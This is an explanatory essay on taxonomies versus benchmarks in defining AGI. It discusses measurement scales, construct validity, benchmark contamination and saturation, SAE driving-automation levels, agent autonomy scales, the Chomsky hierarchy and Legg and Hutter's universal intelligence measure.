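# Can AI intelligence be classified without measuring performance? Taxonomies, benchmarks and the definition of AGI

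## What a taxonomy of intelligence does and what a benchmark does

A taxonomy of intelligence sorts systems into classes by stated criteria. The systems may be people, animals or computer programs, and the classes may be as coarse as "narrow" and "general". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare the scores of several systems. AI companies mostly report their progress in benchmark scores, but the most influential terms in public argument are names of classes. The best known is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which commonly means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Its exact definition is disputed, and in 2026 people were arguing over whether one model, GPT-6 Astra, was already AGI. That argument involves an older question of whether anyone can define a class of intelligent systems without measuring how well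 its members perform.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and fast as a human brain that can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and serve almost anywhere an operation would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which appeared in 2007 with Cassio Pennachin as co-editor. There it meant systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve ones they did not know about when they were built. Neither definition includes a test or a pass mark. They could also cover different machines, since Gubrud's partly compares a system with a brain and Goertzel and Pennachin's puts much more emphasis on learning.

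### Kinds and degrees

Sorting and scoring are easy to confuse because both can produce numbers. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) counted any assignment of numerals to things by a rule as measurement, then divided scales by what readers can conclude from the numerals. On a nominal scale, numerals are only names, like the numbers given to football players. Number 8 is not twice number 4, and the two players could swap numbers without any loss of information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, adds rank but doesn't show how far apart the ranks are. On an interval scale, equal gaps represent equal differences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales whose zeros are set by convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one object can be twice as long as another.

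A plain taxonomy is a nominal scale in Stevens's scheme. Stevens admitted that many people would think it absurd to call naming a measurement, and did not dispute the objection. The scheme classes intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and Stevens saw no need to define zero intelligence.

The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that people easily mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule because its results are numbers. People can make the same mistake with benchmarks. The percentage of questions a system answers correctly is a valid count of correct answers, with a true zero, but as a measure of ability it may only rank systems, because nothing guarantees that the step from 40% to 50% takes as much extra ability as the step from 85% to 95%. Statisticians have attacked Stevens's typology, notably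 Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, but they object to using it to dictate which statistics an analyst may run, and the distinction between naming and ranking still holds.

### What makes a member, and how anyone can tell

A whale is a mammal because it descends from mammals. People can't see descent, so they recognise a whale as a mammal by traits such as breathing air, having warm blood and suckling its young. These traits are evidence that an animal meets the criterion of descent, not the criterion itself, so a trout engineered to give milk would still be a fish.

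Classes of AI systems have the same structure. A system belongs to the class of systems that keep learning after release if experience changes it internally after release. An observer would probably check this by testing the system, letting it practise, and testing it again, but its performance would serve only as evidence of the change. In the class of systems that score above 85% on a named exam, the score is the criterion, so it settles whether a system belongs. An argument about whether a taxonomy "depends on performance" can go on for a long time if one side means the criterion and the other means the evidence.

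Evidence for classifying a system can come from inspecting its design instead of testing it. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), separate properties of a system's design, such as its type of learning algorithm, from properties that emerge when it interacts with the world, such as its performance on a task. In white-box evaluation, an engineer can look for design properties by inspecting the implementation. Black-box evaluation uses only inputs, outputs and their consequences. Burnell and colleagues note that developers of the leading AI systems often do not disclose the inner workings, so outsiders have to infer a system's mechanism from its behaviour, even if the class is defined by mechanism.

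### Three ways to leave performance out

"Independent of performance" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in strength.

A class is *benchmark-independent* if its criterion names no particular test. The class "systems that can do most office jobs as well as the average employee" qualifies, even though its criterion is entirely about performance.

A class is *level-independent* if its criterion ignores how well a system does. One example is "systems that take on tasks in at least fifty fields". A machine that plays chess and writes sonnets badly gets the same credit for those two fields as one that does both superbly. This is a criterion of generality, meaning breadth as distinct from skill, and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI put the two on separate axes. But somebody has to decide what counts as taking on a task, because a system that gives the same irrelevant answer to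 every question has in some sense responded in every field. Any sensible rule that excludes such a system brings back a minimum standard of success.

A class is *fully performance-independent* if membership depends on role, structure or mechanism and not on success at tasks. An example is the class of programs that choose a move by searching ahead through possible moves. A program that does this belongs to the class even if it loses every game.

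An argument for the weakest of these claims does not support the strongest. Showing that AGI needs no official exam does not show that it needs no performance.

### Four machines, sorted three times

Suppose someone wants to sort a pocket calculator, a chess engine, GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) and an agent from late 2026. The agent is a large language model inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, memory and tools.

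Suppose a test consists of a hundred multiplications of two four-digit numbers, whose products fit on an eight-digit display. The calculator gets them all right. The agent does too if its harness lets it run a program, but it might get a few wrong unaided, so we can place it second. GPT-2 would get almost none right. The chess engine scores zero because it cannot accept the questions as input.

Sorting by breadth gives a different order. The agent comes first by a wide margin, since it can write software, summarise contracts, do mathematics and play some chess. GPT-2 comes second because it can continue a recipe, a news story or a poem. It often does so badly, but breadth doesn't measure quality. The calculator and the chess engine tie for last, with one field each.

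Classifying the systems by mechanism groups them without ranking them. The calculator runs fixed arithmetic procedures. The engine searches through positions and evaluates them. GPT-2 and the model inside the agent are both neural networks that learned from huge amounts of text and produce their output one fragment at a time. A coarse scheme puts these two together, though a finer one could separate them because the newer model has had a great deal of further training.

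| System | Rank on the multiplication test | Rank by breadth | Class by mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 1 | 3 (tied) | Fixed arithmetic |
| Late-2026 agent | 2 | 1 | Neural network trained on text |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 2 | Neural network trained on text |
| Chess engine | 4 | 3 (tied) | Search through positions |

If a chess tournament replaces the multiplication test, the engine moves from last place to first, but the other two columns of the table don't change. This stability is the main attraction of a taxonomy that uses no test scores. The main worry is that the mechanism column puts GPT-2 beside a system that can do far more, and most people who ask how intelligent a machine is want to know about that difference.

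### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

One answer is to deny that there is anything beyond the scores to classify. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test," meaning that measurable intelligence must, at the start, be the capacity to do well in intelligence tests. He reasoned from the observations that people differ widely on an intelligence test, that they get about the same score when they repeat it, and that a second test puts them in roughly the same order.

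People who quote the slogan tend to drop "at the start". Boring called the definition narrow and meant it to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and the same article begins extending it. The parts of a test battery correlate with each other less strongly than whole batteries do, so Boring took each part to involve a common factor, intelligence, plus some special ability. On this view, no test measures pure intelligence. Boring compared the common factor to power in the physicist's sense, work done in a given time, and the special abilities to machines that use the power. Some competent army surgeons did poorly on the army's tests, and Boring's explanation was that they had taken longer to acquire their skill.

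Taken strictly, the slogan makes criterion and evidence the same thing. The physicist Percy Bridgman turned the idea into a general doctrine in 1927, holding that a concept means nothing more than the operations that measure it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains, Bridgman accepted that two sets of operations strictly give two concepts, so length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal should have separate names. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would then multiply without end and science would lose any unified account of things. Applied to AI, the doctrine would give each benchmark its own concept of intelligence, and correcting a benchmark's answer key would create another. It also makes every test valid automatically, because if a test defines a concept, nobody can ask whether it measures that concept well.

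Bridgman had a partial reply, that scientists may keep a single name where two procedures agree over the range they share. Boring's correlations serve a similar purpose. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) offers a modern defence based on mutualism, a model in which separate abilities strengthen one another as they develop, so that scores correlate without a single underlying cause. If the model is right, a test total is only a weighted sum, and choosing between two totals is a practical matter that depends mainly on which one predicts better. This is a respectable view of IQ, but it is not much use to a taxonomist, because a high value on an index does not by itself put anything into a kind.

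### Getting from a score to a claim

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave psychologists a way to argue that a test measures something beyond performance on the test itself. A construct is an attribute that a tester supposes people have and expects to show up in their performance. It may come in degrees, like cheerfulness, or be something a person has or lacks, like amnesia, so a construct can be a kind. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its intended construct. Because no single outside standard settles this, the tester works out what else should be true if the interpretation is right, checks whether it is, and tries to eliminate rival explanations.

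Their best illustration is temperature. People first judged it by touch. Then they found that a mercury column matched touch fairly well, that observers agreed on its readings, and that melting points were much more regular when measured with it. Eventually a theory of molecules explained why. By then people trusted the thermometer more than touch, even though they had first trusted it because it matched touch. A test can become trusted in this way only if there is more to the concept than the test.

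Many AI benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean, Kearns and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

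GSM8K also illustrates contamination, where test questions or close variants get into a model's training data. Models did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign that they had been trained on the originals. Even if nobody cheats, a field that keeps whichever methods raise a particular score ends up with methods fitted to that test.

Saturation is a different problem: the test stops telling the best systems apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but that ceiling is still some way off, they speak of stagnation. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the uncertainty in that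 gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. S runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the top models' scores get closer. For example, on a test with 1,000 questions, the best model might score 95% and the fifth best 92%. To reduce the effect of large test sizes, the method uses the square root of the number of questions, about 32. This makes SE about 0.062, R about 0.48 and S about 0.79, which counts as high saturation.

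By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on the discount. If all 1,000 questions are counted, the same two scores give an S below 0.001. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the discount across their whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their order hardly changed. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the count. Keeping test questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few for a firm conclusion.

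If a saturated test was valid, the models may have mastered the task. The test may also have been too small or too coarse to detect the differences that remain, and the top scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What a system computes and how it does so

Even a valid, fresh, unsaturated test can fail to show what kind of system is being tested. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in 1904. He answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry concluded that the ability was genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse was stopping in response to tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

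The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, alongside a modern counterpart. Her group gave people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids (a simpler relative of ARC-AGI), and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The models' other rules were wrong, or fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea, sometimes by exploiting the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours. A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, though Mitchell reports that the rules almost always matched the grids the models produced. Those models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide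 to current ones, but the method is still useful. When working from images, the models sometimes gave the right rule but failed to draw the grid, so scores can also understate a model's ability.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, and why, from the procedure it uses and from the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register, for example, can add in decimal or binary, with gears or transistors, and produce the same total. Burnell and colleagues invoke Marr when they say that their taxonomy of cognitive abilities covers what a system can accomplish and not how, which lets them compare machines and people without prescribing a design.

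A score on right answers is direct evidence of what a system computes, at least for the questions on the test. It is much weaker evidence of how the system computes it, since many procedures can give the same answers. Pfungst worked out how the horse produced its answers from its behavior alone. He chose conditions in which a horse that could count would behave differently from one that could read faces, then observed what the horse did.

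## Classifications that use no test scores

Car makers already classify driving automation without test scores, using six levels defined in J3016, a document from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. AI researchers have adapted those levels for software agents, and others have proposed schemes based on what machines can learn or which parts they contain. All of these schemes classify systems, but it is less clear that they classify intelligence.

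### Who does the driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2018) describes how a person and a machine share the job of driving, which it calls the dynamic driving task. The task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It doesn't include deciding where to go.

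SAE International's *J3016* (2021) classifies a driving automation feature by five criteria: whether it controls steering or speed, whether it controls both at once, whether it also watches the road and responds, whether it handles the fallback, and whether it works only in certain conditions. The fallback is the response when something breaks or the car is about to leave those conditions, and it requires a person or the system to keep driving or bring the car to a safe stop.

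| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Person on standby | Limited |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
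| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but doesn't steer, is level 1. A feature that does both is level 2, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. At level 3 the driver can stop supervising but must take over when the system signals. A level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over. If a motorway feature reaches the end of the motorway and the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop. Level 5 removes the limits on conditions, so the system can drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled person reasonably could. It may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm, since a human driver couldn't drive through one either.

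### Design intent and safety record

The 2021 edition states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. SAE's reason is partly practical, because no complete set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. A level 5 car that meets one road it can't handle doesn't automatically drop to level 4. A level 4 prototype is still level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to intervene. Likewise, someone who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving still officially has the role of standing by to take over.

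The September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* has simpler short descriptions of the levels, but it still defines roles by the system's design, not necessarily by anyone's actual performance. It also says it is not a safety standard.

SAE also calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, in Stevens's sense, and rules out fractions such as "level 2.5". The machine's share of the work never shrinks as the numbers rise, but a bigger share of a job doesn't make the job harder. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been level 4 for decades, while a level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology. Reading the levels as a ranking of intelligence would put the shuttle above that feature.

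### Waymo's level

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody driving, but only in certain places, which makes them level 4. Waymo says they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. A regulator could nevertheless bar them from freeways and let them keep running on city streets.

A car's crash record does not affect its level of automation. If Waymo's cars crashed twice as often as human drivers, a regulator would have good reason to ban them, but they would still be level 4 cars.

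The freeway ban wouldn't change the level either. Under the closest passage in J3016, a car that can drive on all US roads but may not legally cross into Canada still counts as level 5, because the limit is legal and not technological. This applies even more clearly to level 4, which already assumes limited conditions. If Waymo redesigned its system to stay off freeways, those conditions would be narrower, and so would the usage specification, SAE's term for the level combined with its conditions, but the level would still be 4.

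The role of Waymo's remote staff could change the car's level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a Waymo car may ask for human assistance in unusual cases. SAE International allows remote assistants at levels 4 and 5, but a feature that sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is level 3. To check Waymo's level, an outsider would need to find out what those staff do when a car gets into trouble, and crash statistics wouldn't help much with that.

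Performance does enter J3016, but indirectly. The manufacturer must intend the car to succeed at the driving task and, from level 4 up, the fallback. Level 5 also includes a comparison with a typically skilled human driver. Manufacturers normally assign levels using what they know from design, development and testing. Under the US policy described in Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers chose the level and the regulator told them if it disagreed. If a company called a hopeless prototype level 5, J3016 has no maximum crash rate that would rule out the label. But if the engineers never had any reason to think the car could drive everywhere, it's hard to believe that they designed it to.

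J3016 is independent of benchmarks and almost entirely independent of performance, because it classifies how the work of driving is divided between the human and the system, not how intelligent the system is.

### Autonomy levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the same approach to software. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. For example, a company could sell the same model as two email assistants, one that asks before sending each message and one that sends messages without asking. The user is an approver in the first product and more or less an observer in the second, although the model is equally good at writing emails in both.

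Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels more directly. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people in charge of it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs human input for critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances. They place Waymo at A.4. They place AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, at only A.3 despite its skill at Go, because people had to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, an early AI agent, is also at A.3, although it could do a far wider range of tasks.

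Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with such differences by rating each system separately for autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI also come with a separate scale for autonomy. But the wording of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale isn't entirely free of performance, since a system has to be able to "perform" its tasks. Their generality scale, which rates what a system can do rather than who is in charge, explicitly depends on performance because it counts the domains in which an agent shows "mastery" or operates successfully.

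A higher autonomy level is not always an achievement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless people have robustly aligned the system and tightly limited its capabilities and effects. A developer can also raise an agent's level simply by removing the step where it asks permission, which does not make the agent more intelligent.

### Ranking machines by what they can learn

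*Intelligence May Not Be Computable*, a 2019 article in *American Scientist* by the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, proposes a scheme that looks much more like a classification of intelligence. The scheme ranks machines by learning power. Machines at a lower level cannot learn functions that machines at a higher level can. A function is a rule that gives an output for each input, such as a name for each photograph of a face. Denning and Lewis say the scheme needs no definition of intelligence and is "scientifically quantifiable".

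| Level | What the machine does | Examples in the article |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Automation | Controls a process in a fixed way, often with feedback | Thermostat, autopilot |
| 1: Rule-based systems | Applies rules that programmers wrote | Deep Blue (chess), XCON (computer orders) |
| 2: Supervised learning | Adjusts itself to match labelled examples | Neural network that recognises faces |
| 3: Unsupervised learning | Improves without an outside trainer | AutoClass (astronomy), AlphaGo, AlphaZero |
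| 4: Multiagent interactions | Solves problems through many interacting agents, sometimes including people | HEARSAY (speech), human-computer chess teams |
| 5: Creative AI | Creates without the help of a team | None in 2019 |
| 6: Aspirational AI | Thinks, understands and is conscious | None in 2019 |

The criterion is a good idea, but the levels don't follow it. A thermostat can't learn new functions, and neither could XCON, which worked out computer configurations by applying rules taken from experts. XCON did something much more complicated than a thermostat does, but that difference came from what programmers put into it.

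Levels 2 and 3 both involve learning, but they differ in where the training signal comes from. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned a function from positions to moves in chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Suppose an engineer records a vast number of positions with the move AlphaZero chose in each, then uses them as labelled examples to train a second network of the same design. In principle, the second network can learn the same function, or something very close to it, though it couldn't have found those moves without AlphaZero's games to copy. The source of the training signal is an important difference between the two machines, but it doesn't change which functions they can learn.

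AlphaGo doesn't fit neatly at level 3. Denning and Lewis write that it started with the rules of Go and no example games, but the version that beat Lee Sedol trained on human games before it played against itself. It therefore used the methods of both levels.

Level 4 is defined by how the system is organised. One computer can run a thousand agents in turn, so a single machine can learn whatever a group of software agents can. Adding people to the group makes a bigger difference, but then the system at level 4 is no longer just a machine. Denning and Lewis's main evidence for such teams is that, after 1997, teams of competent players and good chess programs beat the best machines, which is also a performance result.

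Denning and Lewis name no functions for the top two levels. Level 5 requires creativity, which they describe as a social process involving many human judgements, so presumably people have to judge the output. They found no machine at that level in 2019. AI systems have since produced original proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, so it is now much harder to claim that no machine has reached Level 5, but the article gives no rule for deciding. Level 6 mixes abilities, such as reasoning, with consciousness and sentience, which are not obviously functions from inputs to outputs.

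The hierarchy does not support Denning and Lewis's conclusion that human intelligence is not computable, because an empty row in a table of existing machines cannot prove that. To prove that something is not computable, one has to identify a function and show that no program computes it, as Alan Turing did for the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

A modern language model is even harder to classify under this scheme. In the first stage of training, it predicts the next fragment of text. This is supervised learning in form, because each fragment serves as a label for the text before it, but it could also count as level 3, because nobody had to write the labels. Developers then usually train the model on example answers that people wrote, which is level 2. Next comes reinforcement learning, where the model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked.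 When a program checks the answers, this resembles AlphaGo's self-play, at level 3. If someone then deploys fifty copies of the model as a team, the team is at level 4. The model has no single place in the scheme because most of the levels describe stages of training or ways of deploying a machine. Even two networks with identical connection weights could belong to different levels, if one had learned by trial and error and the other had copied it.

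### The Chomsky hierarchy

Machines can be ranked by which functions they can handle, and one such ranking is backed by proofs. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced it in the 1950s to classify grammars, and computer scientists later matched each class of grammar to a type of abstract machine. Each machine has to decide whether a given string of symbols belongs to a certain set, called a language.

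The weakest machine, a finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It recognises the *regular* languages, such as all strings with an even number of 1s. If it is given a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible, it can recognise the *context-free* languages, including correctly nested brackets. A machine with freely accessible memory proportional to the length of its input can recognise the *context-sensitive* languages, such as strings made of some word repeated twice. The most powerful machine, the Turing machine, has unlimited memory and can carry out any computation that a computer program can.

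Each machine can do everything that the weaker ones can, and something they can't. The language that consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on) shows this for the first step, from finite automata to machines with a stack. Suppose a finite automaton with k states recognised exactly this language. There are more inputs of 1 to k + 1 a's than there are states, so two different inputs, with i and j a's, would leave the automaton in the same state, and it would respond identically to whatever followed. Since it must accept i a's followed by i b's, it would also accept j a's followed by i b's, which don't match. So no finite automaton can recognise this language. A machine with a stack can, by adding an item for each a and removing one for each b.

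This classification provides at least half of what Denning and Lewis wanted. It defines each class by a mechanism and involves no test. A theorem proves what the weaker machines cannot compute, but finding out what a neural network will learn from examples takes further work.

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on short sequences from 15 tasks at different levels of the hierarchy, then tested them on much longer ones. This tested whether a network had learned the general rule or only fitted the training examples. They counted a task as solved if accuracy on the longer sequences reached 90%. Plain recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, generalised only on regular tasks. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, could also handle some tasks that need counting. To do well on context-free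 and context-sensitive tasks, networks generally needed an added stack or memory tape. In many of the failures, the network had fitted its training data perfectly and more training didn't help.

The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, fits the hierarchy badly. In these experiments it failed to learn to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, which a two-state automaton can do, but it succeeded at a sorting task from the context-sensitive level. Later theory explains part of this. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the power of an idealised transformer depends on how many intermediate steps it can write before it answers. If the number of steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input, it can recognise every regular language, which it probably can't do when it has to answer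 at once. So a developer can change a model's class without changing its weights, by allowing it more intermediate steps.

Researchers therefore use performance to place real networks in the hierarchy, even though the classes are defined without it. Theory alone can't place them. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995) proved that recurrent networks with unlimited numerical precision can simulate any Turing machine, but the plain recurrent networks in the experiments behaved more like finite automata. The 90% threshold is a performance measure, but it is unusually well founded because both the tasks and the reason to expect failure come from theory.

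A more basic problem with using the hierarchy to classify intelligence is that it measures what kinds of memory and procedure a machine has available. These limit which problems the machine can solve, but reveal very little about whether it will work out how to solve them. A ten-line program with a stack can check nested brackets at depths where people lose count, but it will never do anything else. An ordinary programming language, given enough memory, is already in the top class.

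### Counting components

A more recent proposal is openly about intelligence and openly hostile to performance measures. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that standards such as "outperforming 90% of humans" are evaluation metrics that people mistake for definitions. They tell engineers how well a system does, but not what to build. Their alternative takes five components from theories of human cognition:

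- embodied sensory fusion, which combines several senses through contact with the real world or a good simulation;
- core directives, the basic drives from which curiosity and other motives grow;
- a dynamic schemata module, which organises knowledge into frameworks and revises them with experience;
- a highly interconnected multi-expert architecture, made of specialised modules that exchange information;
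- an orchestration layer, which coordinates the rest and monitors the system's own thinking.

A system's level is the number of components it has. If C(S) is the set of components that system S successfully implements, then

Level(S) = |C(S)|

so a system with any three of them is level 3. "True Intelligence" needs a sixth quality, interconnectedness, which Subasioglu and Subasioglu consider unmeasurable and expect to produce consciousness. For practical purposes they treat level 5 as equivalent to it.

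The formula weights every component equally and ignores which ones are present, so it can give the same rank to systems that aren't meaningfully comparable. There are ten ways to have exactly two of the five components, and two level 2 systems may share none. One could be a small robot that combines several senses and has a built-in drive to keep itself charged, while the other could be a bodiless program with specialist modules and a coordinator.

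Deciding whether a component is present takes both structural and functional evidence. Structural evidence is a distinct module with that component's purpose, so a by-product of one undivided network doesn't count. Functional evidence is behaviour that shows the component doing its job, and assessing it means looking at how the system solves a task as well as whether it does. Under a strict reading of the structural requirement, a single large network that reliably notices and corrects its own mistakes gets no credit for an orchestration layer, because engineers can't point to a separate part that does the monitoring.

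The component with the most mathematics is also hard to define precisely. Subasioglu and Subasioglu treat each schema S_k as a probability model and use its probability given new information X, written P(S_k | X), to decide what the system does. If the probability is above a threshold, the system absorbs the information into that schema. If every schema falls below a second, lower threshold, it creates a new one. But if these are ordinary probabilities over the existing schemas, they must add up to 1. A system with one schema would always give it a probability of 1, however badly it fitted, and would never create another. With four schemas, at least one always has a probability of 25% or more. The rule needs to measure whether any schema fits well, but these probabilities only measure which fits best. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call the formula preliminary and say they aren't proposing an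 algorithm, so this is fixable. For now, though, nobody can determine whether a design qualifies by checking it against the definition.

The biggest difficulty is justifying the choice of these five components. Subasioglu and Subasioglu give a reason for each and an example of what goes wrong without it. An AI with no body can describe heaviness perfectly but can't grasp why a big, hollow object may be easier to lift than a small, dense one. Without core directives, an AI stops exploring when its external rewards run out. Without good schemata, an AI that has learned to saw wood may not realise that it shouldn't saw fabric. Without a multi-expert architecture, an AI may recognise a bouncing ball and a drumbeat but miss that the ball is hitting the drum. Without an orchestration layer, an AI may invent a medical diagnosis and not warn that its confidence is low.

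Each of these is a failure to do something. The components are said to be necessary because systems without them will perform badly. That is a good argument, but it makes performance the reason for the criterion. It also means that test results could refute the criterion. If a text-only model correctly answers every question about hollow and dense objects, including new ones, the example no longer supports the need for a body. One can reply that the model still doesn't *truly* understand weight. But if the missing understanding affects something the model can do, a suitable test could detect it, and if it affects nothing, it is hard to say why a classification of intelligence should take it into account.

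The plan for measuring progress supports the same conclusion. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call for new benchmarks of fluid reasoning, generalisation between domains, self-monitoring and self-set goals, and suggest ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, as a possible model for the first. Fluid reasoning isn't on the list of five components, and neither the multi-expert architecture nor sensory fusion gets its own benchmark. For level 5, the "ultimate benchmark" would be open-ended adaptability across complex, novel tasks, together with a coherent sense of self-agency. Many people would define general intelligence as something close to that adaptability.

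A classification can leave out performance by appealing only to the human brain. The five components then matter because people have them, and the levels measure how closely a machine's design resembles ours. This is coherent and would be useful for some purposes. But people also have livers and need sleep, and the obvious reason to leave those off the list is that they seem to contribute less to what we can think and do. A strict scale of resemblance would also give a low level to a machine that thought better than any living person by some other method. Researchers who define intelligence by a single working principle, such as adaptation, avoid the arbitrary list, but they still have to explain why that principle is the right one.

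## Universal intelligence: a measure over every computable task

A definition of intelligence can be based on performance without relying on particular tests. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) tries to do this by scoring a system on every task a computer could set. Shane Legg reinvented the term AGI in 2001, and Marcus Hutter had already developed a mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent. After surveying expert definitions of intelligence, they settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that phrase into a formula.

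An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, sees the result, and keeps the coins if the guess was right. A game of chess, an exam or a job can take the same form. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

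Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in that program halves the weight.

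Kolmogorov complexity is low for anything with a simple pattern. A short program can print a trillion zeros by repeating one command, but the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because a finite total can't be spread evenly over infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

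IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others. A crude agent that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher. Remembering earlier moves and planning a step ahead each raise the score further. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

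No computer can run AIXI, and nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. If one could, it could be used in a second program, perhaps 10,000 bits long, that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But this second program would be a 10,000-bit description of a string that supposedly has no description shorter than a million bits. Trying all the shorter programs doesn't help either, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

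Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check for every regularity, but if mathematicians defined randomness by a list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. In the same way, an agent's rewards on a sample of environments are evidence of its universal intelligence, but the whole sum defines it.

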